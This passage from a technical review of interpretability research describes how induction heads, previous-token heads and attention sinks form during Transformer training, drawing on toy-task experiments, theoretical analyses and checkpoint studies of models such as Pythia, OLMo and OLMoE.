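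The key matrices began learning only after the output matrix had learned its pairs, which it could do on its own while attention was still nearly uniform. When "q" recurs, its output "m" must already be in the context, whereas other characters are no more common there than usual. A plain average of the context therefore contains slightly more "m" than usual, which is enough to teach the output matrix to copy. Accuracy is still poor because the average also contains all the other characters. This is the first stage of two-stage training, here in a two-layer network on text where order matters.

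The model learned the second layer's key matrix more easily with the first layer's frozen than it learned the first layer's with the second's frozen, but it learned both best when they were trained together. The first layer learned to attend to the previous position much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Attending to a trigger's first occurrence is enough to solve the task, and that occurrence usually comes early.

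Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps can build the circuit by updating the output matrix, then the second-layer key matrix, then the first-layer key matrix. The proof assumes unlimited data and updates to one matrix at a time, so it doesn't show that ordinary training follows this order. The freezing experiments are better evidence that it does.

When Bietti and colleagues trained everything together on complete sequences, the model learned the ordinary character pairs quickly and the trigger pairs much later. The output matrix's recall also rose early, but this hardly improved predictions from context until the key matrices' recall rose too. The induction head formed later when triggers were fewer, rarer or varied between sequences. Bietti and colleagues suspect that fewer or rarer triggers slow the output matrix's learning, while varied triggers slow the key matrices'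 learning because they have more pairs to store.

### A new chain for every sequence

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, removed the fixed pairs. They generated each sequence from a Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. They drew new transition probabilities for every sequence, usually with a vocabulary of two or three tokens, so a model cannot store particular pairs in its weights and must estimate the probabilities from the context.

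A model could predict uniformly, count how often each token has occurred (the unigram strategy), or count what has followed earlier copies of the current token (the bigram strategy). Every table is equally likely in advance, so the best bigram estimate adds one to each count:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times any token has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. Suppose the context is "a b a b b a".

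| Strategy | Evidence in the context | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0.5 |
| Unigram | Three a's and three b's | 0.5 |
| Bigram | b has followed a twice, and a has never followed a | $(2+1)/(2+2) = 0.75$ |

Without the added ones, the bigram estimate would be 1, which is too confident after two observations.

A two-layer attention-only Transformer went through these strategies in order. Its loss dropped quickly to the unigram level, stayed there for a long time, then dropped again to nearly the best possible value. Edelman and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities with those of each strategy, and the closest match changed from uniform to unigram to bigram. A one-layer model's loss never made the second drop. When the next token depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with the trigram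 strategy.

To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning the bigram solution, Edelman and colleagues changed the chains used in training. With two tokens, if a is as likely to change to b as b is to change to a, both are equally common in the long run, so counting them doesn't help predict the next one. Models trained on chains where unigram counts are useless learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. The unigram solution therefore seems to delay the bigram one.

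*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes Edelman and colleagues for assuming unlimited data and for not examining how robust a trained model is to a change in the distribution of chains. The first criticism is fair, since real training data is finite. The second is only partly fair, because their experiment on unigram counts trained models on one distribution and tested them on another.

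### How the first layer finds the previous token

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simpler model with two trainable parts. A matrix $W_k$ matches tokens, as the second layer does, and a list $v$ contains the first layer's weight for each distance back (0, 1, 2 and so on). The bigram strategy needs a diagonal $W_k$, which matches each token to itself, and a $v$ that is zero except at the entry for one position back.

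With a two-token vocabulary and equal starting weights, the first gradient step favours the diagonal of $W_k$ by a ratio of about four to one. The first step on $v$ does little to single out the previous position. The weight for looking back $m$ positions in a context of $t$ tokens increases by an amount roughly proportional to $(t-m)(t-m+1)/2$. For $t=100$, this is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for the previous one and 1,275 for the token 50 positions back. The weight for the previous position becomes the largest only at the second step, once $W_k$ has begun to match tokens. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the full Transformer.

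Their calculation also predicts that, on the way to the right answer, the first layer will mistakenly favour looking back one, three or five positions over looking back two or four. Write $p$ for the probability that a changes to b and $q$ for the probability that b changes to a. Each step along the chain multiplies the correlation between tokens by $\lambda = 1-p-q$, which is positive for some chains and negative for others. The benefit of looking back $m$ positions varies as $\lambda^{m+1}$. For odd $m$ this is never negative, so it adds up across chains, while for even $m$ it largely cancels. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in real Transformers shortly before the second drop in loss, which is good evidence that the simple model describes something that happens in larger ones.

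A previous-token head is useful here only because each token depends on the one before it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) lets each position depend on any one earlier position, called its parent. A hidden graph specifies the parents and stays the same throughout training, while the transition probabilities change with every sequence. If every position's parent is the position just before it, this is Edelman and colleagues' task. In another version, position 2 depends on position 1, position 4 on position 3, and so on, as in a list of questions and answers.

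Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer and kept each layer's output in separate coordinates, which made the weights easier to read. In the first layer, each position came to attend to its parent in the hidden graph. The second layer matched identical tokens, and almost all other weights stayed small. The same pattern appeared with several graphs.

Their proof explains how gradient descent can find the parents. The gradient for the first layer contains the chi-squared mutual information between tokens, which measures how far a pair is from independent:

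$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y}\frac{P(x,y)^2}{P(x)P(y)} - 1.$$

In a Markov chain over two tokens that repeats the previous token 90 per cent of the time, neighbours have $I = 0.64$ and tokens two positions apart have $I = 0.41$. In general, a token cannot share more information with its grandparent than with its parent (the data processing inequality), so the largest entries of the gradient are at the parents. The proof covers graphs in which each position has at most one parent. Nichani and colleagues found experimentally that models divide the graph among their heads when positions have several parents.

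### Three numbers that make an induction head

In 2023, Gautam Reddy proposed a simplified model of an induction head with only three adjustable parameters, placed directly in the attention scores. The model can show how a head would develop if three such parameters controlled it, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent on full weight matrices should behave this way. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived this behavior in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

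They first trained a standard two-layer Transformer without MLPs on lists of item–label pairs, each followed by a query item whose label the model had to give. When they expressed the weight matrices in terms of token and position embeddings, each matrix had one dominant block, with large values along the diagonal or a line just beside it.

They then analysed a simplified network on the same task. If the weights start at zero, the data has no preferred direction and each update uses the whole data distribution, then the weight matrices always remain combinations of 19 fixed patterns, however many weights the model has. In experiments, three of the 19 coefficients grew large:

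- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- $\gamma$ copies the attended label to the output.

According to Muşat and colleagues, these correspond exactly to Reddy's three numbers. When they allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 did not need to change for it to form.

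They also proved that the three always pass 0.5 in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. For a long list of $N$ pairs, $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$ to get there, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$, and therefore the complete circuit, take time proportional to $N^2$.

$\gamma$ grows first because untrained attention averages over the context, which includes the correct label, so copying that average to the output lowers the loss a little. The second layer can then start to match items because the untrained first layer has already put a trace of each item into its label. Later labels average over more positions and contain less of any given item, so an item is slightly easier to find through its own label. With 50 pairs, the last label averages over 100 positions and gives its own item a weight of 1/100. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, the first layer has a strong gradient and $\alpha$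 grows quickly.

Bietti and colleagues found this same order on very different data, with the output first and the previous-token step last. Muşat and colleagues' result on timing depends on strong assumptions, though. It assumes that training starts from zero and changes only three numbers, that all input vectors are perpendicular, and that the query always refers to the last pair.

### Changing parts of the circuit during training

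Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested causes directly with clamping, which fixes chosen activations at set values throughout training. Clamping lets researchers supply or remove part of the circuit from the start and see how the rest learns.

Their task uses pictures of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a dataset for learning from few examples. Each sequence contains two labeled pictures and a third picture of the same class as one of them. The labels are random in each sequence, so the model has to use the context. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in the second layer and five possible labels.

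Accuracy first stalled at 50 per cent, above the 20 per cent expected by chance. The model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not to match labels to pictures. Edelman and colleagues' model reaches the same incomplete solution in its unigram stage, as does Muşat and colleagues' model when only $\gamma$ has grown. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as several second-layer heads became induction heads.

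Removing any one of these heads from the finished model barely changed its accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it by about 1 per cent. When Singh and colleagues instead kept only one head at a time, several did well alone. The strongest reached 98 per cent, and the other seven together did about as well. The heads' contributions add up, so each can partly replace another, and tests that remove one head at a time can make useful heads appear to do nothing.

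The extra heads also speed up training. With a single second-layer head active from the start, the model still solved the task, but its sudden improvement came later, at a time that depended on which head was active. The strongest head in the full model was also the fastest to learn when it was the only one active. But the second head to emerge in the full model was the third slowest on its own, so heads seem to affect each other's development. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

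Using clamping, Singh and colleagues identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the sudden drop in loss. One copies the attended label to the output. Most earlier work had treated this step as easy and focused on how the circuit finds the right label. Bietti's and Muşat's results also show that copying is a separate step that has to be learned, though it comes early in their settings.

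### Heads that start by learning the same thing

Models can learn in stages without matching and copying across two layers. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found stages in a single layer, where no head depends on the output of an earlier one. In their main task, the next token depends on the previous 12 positions, divided into three groups of four. The nearest group has the strongest influence and the farthest has the weakest. Three heads can solve the task by attending to one group each.

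By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues compared the full model with models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions approached those of each restricted model in turn, so it learned where each group was and how to use it at about the same time.

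They explain this through symmetry. Identical heads receive identical gradients, so they can never diverge. A simplified version of the model with all attention weights starting at exactly zero learned one pattern and then stopped improving. Small random differences allow the heads to diverge, and smaller starting weights made learning slower. Training passes near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but still decreases in some direction. Near such a point, a small difference $\epsilon$ between heads typically grows exponentially, so the time to escape depends on $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing the difference from 0.01 to 0.0001 would then roughly double the escape time.

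The number of stages also depends on the relative importance of the groups. When all three were equally influential, the model learned in two stages instead of three, first one group and then the other two together. The mathematical analysis covers a simplified regression task and gives sufficient conditions for the heads to converge on the same pattern before one diverges from it.

### Thresholds in the amount of data

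Yüksel and colleagues also found fewer stages when they reduced the training set. With 600 sequences, the model used the first two groups and gave little attention to the third. More training might not help, because the data may not contain enough evidence for the weakest pattern.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, develop a theory of such limits for a single copying head. Their sequences consist of independent random tokens, and at each position the network must output the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. They ask which attention pattern is most probable given $P$ training sequences and a preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step. They describe every candidate pattern as a mixture of uniform attention and attention to the previous token.

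For softmax attention, the best pattern minimises, up to constants and small terms,

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{g} - \frac{P}{\sigma^2 L}\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,F.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the attention score of the previous token and that of any other, $L$ is the sequence length and $V$ the vocabulary size. The constants $g$ and $\sigma^2$ set the scale of the attention weights and the assumed noise. $F$ is close to 0 for uniform attention and close to 1 for accurate copying. The first term penalizes large weights and does not depend on the amount of data. The second term rewards fitting the data and grows with the amount of data.

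Accurate copying needs a large $\Delta$. To give the previous token 90 per cent of the attention, $\Delta$ must be about 5.4 among 25 positions and about 9.1 among 1,000. Learning a larger $\Delta$ takes more data, so the required number of sequences grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$, where $L$ is the sequence length. By this rule, going from 25 to 100 tokens takes about eight times as many sequences.

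The best solution jumps from uniform attention to copying when the number of training sequences passes a threshold, which is about 300 for a vocabulary of five tokens and a sequence length of 25. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, as when water boils into steam. Networks trained with Adam on datasets of different sizes showed the jump at the predicted size.

In linear attention, which uses the scores directly without a softmax, the change is more gradual. In theory, attention stays at zero until about 23 sequences, then starts to grow evenly over all positions. This is a second-order transition, meaning that attention rises continuously from a definite starting point. From roughly 300 to 400 sequences, copying gradually replaces uniform attention. At least on this task, softmax itself can therefore determine whether the change is sudden or gradual.

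Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, extend the question to several heads. They trained small BERT models on fixed sets of sentences from books and Wikipedia, with a separate run for each dataset size. For each run, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text and measured how often the best head's strongest attention link connected a word to its grammatical parent, for example an adjective to its noun. This score rose sharply within a limited range of dataset sizes, but a steep rise across runs does not prove a true discontinuity.

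In one model that can be solved mathematically, each sequence has one informative token among several random ones, and the network must attend to the informative one. That token's signal is made of a few hidden features of different strengths. As the ratio of sequences to dimensions increases, heads learn the strongest feature first and weaker ones at higher thresholds. With little data and weak regularisation, however, heads can differ because each has fitted different noise, so different attention patterns alone do not show that heads have specialised usefully. The solution uses the replica method from statistical physics, whose key assumption is unproved for this problem, although numerical experiments support it.

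### Why learning looks sudden

These results suggest several explanations for a sudden drop in loss. One is that each part of the circuit gets little useful gradient until the parts after it work, so progress accelerates once they do. Another is that the model relies on a simpler solution for a while, such as unigram counts. Yüksel and colleagues' symmetric heads are a third cause, and the amount of data may be a fourth.

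Some of the suddenness may also come from the measurement. For example, in Muşat and colleagues' model with 50 pairs, the last label gives its own item an attention weight of $e^{\alpha}/(e^{\alpha}+99)$.

| $\alpha$ | Attention to the right item |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.80 |

Even if $\alpha$ rose at a constant rate, attention would stay near zero for a while and then climb steeply, so a steep curve alone is not evidence of an abrupt change in the weights. The plateaus are harder to explain this way, because the model uses a worse strategy for a long time.

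The explanations make different predictions when training time and data vary separately. If interacting parts or symmetric heads cause the delay, better starting weights should shorten it on the same data. If the dataset is below a statistical threshold, longer training on it should not produce the head. Most experiments on artificial sequences cannot separate these explanations because they generate fresh sequences for every batch, so steps and data grow together. Bietti and colleagues' models, for example, had trained on about 150,000 sequences by step 300. Catteau and colleagues show in their solvable model how data thresholds correspond to the times at which heads specialise during such training. Aoyama and colleagues found that with smaller batches the heads form after more steps but fewer tokens, which suggests that neither steps nor data alone determines when they form in real models.

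Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax attention appears without warning at a threshold and is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. Singh and colleagues found that parts of the circuit develop smoothly before performance jumps. These findings are compatible because Lavie and colleagues compare the best solutions for different dataset sizes, whereas Singh and colleagues follow one network through training. A jump between best solutions does not mean that a network's weights jump as it moves between them. Lavie and colleagues also study a single layer without a causal mask, under strong regularisation and in the limit of very wide networks. They leave open whether the jump survives in a two-layer model that predicts the next token, the setting where induction heads form.

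## Observation: attention heads in real pretraining runs

Experiments on artificial sequences show how a copying head can form, but not when one forms in a model trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for copying heads in snapshots of 34 Transformers saved throughout training. The models ranged from small attention-only networks to one with 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

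### A bump in the loss

Their main measure is how much a model gains from a longer context. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th:

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{L}_{50} - \mathcal{L}_{500}.$$

A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

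In models with two or more layers, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed for the rest of training. Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues identified by their prefix-matching scores, formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning score never rose much.

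The average loss also has a small bump in this window, the only place where these curves depart from the typical shape of a steep fall followed by steady flattening. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, don't visibly change an average over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump means that many predictions changed at once.

Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window to see which ones changed. The model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley". A head that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token would cause both changes. This is only one paragraph, but a general improvement in the model would not explain the error.

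The timing has other possible explanations. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay falls in the window, and some small models showed the same pattern on a different dataset. But all the other models saw the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 34 independent runs would be. The timing is also specific to this setup, since batch size and context length affect when induction heads form.

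The constant score after the window is harder to interpret. It is about 0.4 in both small and large models, although large models predict much better. The score is the difference between the losses at two positions, so it doesn't change when both losses fall by the same amount. The heads responsible could also change while the score stays the same. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the end of the window than for the end of training.

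### Which claims are causal

To test whether induction heads cause the rise in the score, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that they would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the key at "sat" now contains "cat" without help from an earlier layer, so a single head can match it. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This shows that an induction mechanism is enough to produce the rise in in-context learning, but not that large models rely on it alone. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as weak evidence for large models.

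The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations, each of which removed one head from a trained network and measured the in-context learning score again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, removal raised the score. The paper's explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either ordinary word statistics or the context, so a model that can no longer use the word statistics gains more from the context. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

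In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also lowered the score. This shows that the heads contribute to the effect, but only suggests that they account for most of it. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models because the compute required grows roughly as the number of weights to the power 1.33, so testing a model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much compute. All the direct causal evidence therefore comes from small models.

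Some heads in large models do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model translates between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should be translated next. Another labels lines of made-up text by their pattern, and gives about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also pass the test on repeated random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94. These two heads and a third that copies literally are only three selected examples, so they cannot show how much of a large model's learning from context works this way.

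### Induction heads in three later models

Xu tracked attention heads across training checkpoints of three public models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, each with about a billion active weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights in total, but it sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLPs in a layer. Xu planned to sample ten checkpoints per model but reports sampling only eight for OLMoE.

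The test text consists of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A returns at the end. For each head, Xu divides the attention from the final A to a chosen position by the average attention to the other positions. A head with a ratio of at least 50 for B counts as an induction head. A head whose highest ratio is for the first token, and is at least 30, counts as a first-token head, or sink. Because the sequences are 256 tokens long, these thresholds require only about a sixth and a tenth of the head's attention, respectively.

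| Milestone, in billions of training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10 per cent of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50 per cent of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |
| Final share of sinks | 58% | 81% | 76% |

These are the latest possible dates, because a head can form at any time between two checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, the main induction head's ratio rose from 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens to 172 at 6.3 billion. A separate calibration by Xu found a head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, so the first strong induction head appeared between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, slightly earlier than in Olsson's models. OLMoE's induction heads were already present at its first public checkpoint, so their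 formation date is unknown.

The outputs of this Pythia head changed before its attention did. Xu measures a head's participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions that its outputs cover over 2,000 test sequences. This head's ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head still gave B less attention than the average position. The same order held for all ten final induction heads that Xu checked in the three models. Sinks and ordinary early-layer heads also show this rise, so it indicates that a head is starting to specialise, but not in what.

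### Attention sinks

In trained language models, many heads give much of their attention to the first token even when its content is irrelevant. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described these attention sinks in 2024 and used them to process long texts more efficiently. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks in next-token models generally, including small ones, and on many kinds of input. Sinks appear only after effective optimisation on enough data. The loss function and the data distribution affect which position becomes the sink.

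In Xu's counts, sinks accumulate over a much longer period than induction heads. In Pythia 1B, sinks make up 11 per cent of heads at 6 billion tokens, 46 per cent at 80 billion and 58 per cent at the end of training. In all three models, the number of induction heads comes close to its final value within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens. Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks come from two separate transitions, which occur at token counts that differ by a factor of 10 to 20 in OLMo 1B and OLMoE.

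That gap partly reflects the choice of milestones, since it compares the first few induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. Only OLMo 1B shows a clear separation between the first induction heads and the first sinks. Its counts show induction heads at 23 billion tokens and no sinks at 52 billion, although Xu elsewhere dates its first sink to 10 billion. OLMoE already has both at its first checkpoint, and Pythia 1B has both at 6 billion tokens. In all three models, however, sinks keep spreading long after the number of induction heads has settled.

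Xu also describes the growth of sinks in OLMo 1B as a sharp phase transition, because their share jumps from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia 1B's training run, so the increase could have been gradual.

The comparison with OLMoE has a similar weakness. Xu lists both models as trained on the same web corpus and attributes OLMoE's smoother growth to its architecture. That explanation depends on the training mixtures being the same, and there is only one run of each model.

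Whether a head becomes a sink also depends on its layer. In all three models, no head in the first two layers counted as a sink at any checkpoint. Pythia 1B's third and fourth layers never gained one, and its first sinks appeared in the seventh layer and above. OLMoE's third layer had none until about 2.5 trillion tokens, long after the middle layers had them. Xu describes sinks as spreading outward from the middle, which fits Pythia 1B and OLMoE better than OLMo 1B, where sinks were first counted in the fourth to sixth of 16 layers.

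### Why models form sinks

The most common explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when nothing matches. If a head can see 1,000 positions and all of them have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds a meaningless average of the whole text to the residual stream.

A sink avoids this. If the first token always has a score of 9, its share of the attention is

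$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+999} \approx 0.89.$$

If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. A real match with a score of 13 gets 98 per cent of the attention, so the head can still act on it.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* supports this account. It found that a sink works much like a bias in the keys, which takes up attention without contributing information to the output. In a simplified form, a head with scores $s_{ij}$ and a bias $b$ has the weights

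$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{l\le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The larger $b$ is, the less attention remains for the actual tokens. The study also replaced the softmax with other functions, such as a sigmoid without normalisation. A sigmoid turns each score into a weight independently, so a head can give every position a weight near zero. Models with up to a billion parameters trained this way formed no sinks. This supports the claim that normalisation helps cause sinks, although the study concludes only that it at least partly accounts for them.

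*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that some tasks in which the correct behaviour depends on a trigger require a sink, so the sink is not a side effect of how training proceeds. A proof for trigger tasks would not by itself show that the sinks in a language model serve the same purpose, since nobody has identified what most of the model's heads do.

Neither account directly explains the depth pattern. Xu suggests that ignoring the text is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several positions, and calls the absence of sinks in the first two layers an architectural limit. But this cannot be a limit of Transformers in general, because the second-layer induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' small models use the first token as a sink when they find no match. The pattern more likely comes from what the early layers of these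 models learn to do.

### Heads that change their job

Xu also found that the induction heads of a finished model are mostly different from the first ones to form. The overlap between the two sets (heads in both divided by heads in either) is 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. Some heads join late, and others lose the pattern. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end. In contrast, no head that became a sink stopped being one in any of the three models.

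Xu tested whether the former induction heads still mattered by removing them and comparing the damage with that from removing random heads. In Pythia 1B, three heads had turned from induction heads into sinks. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model made no measurable difference.

OLMoE's two strongest early heads instead became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. One of them had lost its induction pattern entirely, but removing it from the finished model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing a third OLMoE head, which had become a sink, had no clear effect. The finished models get only 4 to 5 per cent of these sequences right, so a loss of 3 points is most of their accuracy, but the low baseline also makes the measurements noisy.

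The two-head circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe has no separate step for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, so OLMoE presumably uses a variant, perhaps with more than two heads. Only one of the three models shows this change, so it is unclear how common it is.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, report another change of role during training. In the 12 language models they studied, many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task in a prompt, for example "give the opposite of each word", instead of copying a particular token. Removing them reduced performance on tasks with a few worked examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models.

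This weakens the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, at least for this kind of task. It does not contradict Olsson's measurements, which compare the loss at two positions in ordinary text and do not test whether a model can follow worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction first may help a model learn the more complex mechanism, but the order in which the two appear cannot confirm this.

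### A head that develops too late

A model can get worse at a task when one part of a solution develops before another. The most detailed example is Dahiya and Blondin's study of Pythia models that briefly prefer the wrong name in sentences about Mary and John. Early in training, a group of heads starts copying the repeated name, "John", towards the output. In the finished model, other heads counteract this by lowering that name's score, but they are not yet working when the copying begins.

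To check that the early heads carry a particular name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors these heads read at the first "John" with those of a different name. The heads then supported the new name. This is stronger evidence of copying than the fact that removing the heads' contribution helps the model, since many kinds of disruption could have the same effect.

The table follows the main suppressing head of the finished 160-million-weight model, which is in the ninth layer.

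| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The model's performance recovers over the same interval. By step 3,000, the head's attention pattern is nearly fully formed, but its effect on the score is only about a fifth of its final size. The part that determines where the head attends therefore developed well before the part that determines what it does with the tokens it attends to. Because of the spacing between checkpoints, the change in attention may have been faster than it appears in the table.

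Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final query, key, value and output matrices into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The correct name's score went from 0.75 below the wrong name's to 0.85 above it, which closed 35 per cent of the gap to the finished model. The same experiment closed 68 per cent of the gap at 410 million weights and 41 per cent at 1 billion. One late-developing head therefore accounts for much of the improvement at all three sizes, but not all of it. In the finished 160-million-weight model, the correct name still scores higher in 78 per cent of prompts when the head's output is replaced.

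Information at the second "John" also changes from harmful to useful during training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual-stream vectors there with random vectors of the same length, the correct name's relative score rose by 0.92 at step 2,000 but fell by 4.13 at the end of training. Related reversals appear in two GPT-2 training runs, in an OLMo model, and in a different task, where a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a later year.

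It is still unclear why copying develops first. Suppression heads may have nothing to suppress until another head makes the wrong name more likely, or the order may come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin point out that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

### Measuring how heads specialise

Tests for particular attention patterns can find only the kinds of head researchers already know to look for. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general measure of how much information a head's weights contain. The measure is based on the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely one must set the weights to keep the loss low.

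Take the volume $V(t)$ of weight settings near the model's own whose loss differs from the model's by less than $t$. As $t$ shrinks, so does the volume, and the coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0}\,\log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with a loss below $t$ form a disc of area $\pi t$, so halving $t$ halves the area and $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ alone, the second weight can take any value, and the settings with a loss below $t$ form a strip of width $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides the area by only $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The second model has a lower coefficient because one of its weights doesn't affect the loss.

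Real networks are too large for this calculation. Wang and colleagues instead use random sampling to make small changes to the weights, with a preference for settings that have a low loss, and estimate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $w^*$ is the current weights, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ texts and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. To study a single head, they vary only its weights. To study what it does on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, they calculate the loss on that text.

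The method assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Also, nobody knows the true value for a Transformer. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates more than their size, so they compare the curves of different heads across training rather than rely on any single estimate.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the heads' curves start out similar and then separate. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by what they do in the finished model, and a standard clustering method recovered the same groups from the curves alone. Heads that follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching, end with low coefficients. Heads that store many common word combinations end with high coefficients, and in the second layer the coefficient rises with the number of combinations a head has memorised.

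Measuring the coefficients on different kinds of text revealed differences between heads of the same type. The model's two induction heads have nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one has a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and found that the one with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

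Many heads also began with a different function. At about step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict common word combinations. Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler combinations. These values began to fall behind those for ordinary text around the time previous-token heads formed. They interpret this as the heads losing some of what they learned early on as they take on new roles. The result fits the role changes in larger models, but it comes from a very small network without MLPs, where nearly every head has to serve several functions.

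### Heads that become easier to predict from each other

As attention heads specialise during training, some of their internal vectors become more closely related. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a linear map can reconstruct a head's key, query or value vectors from those of other heads, using $R^2$, the share of the variation that the reconstruction explains.

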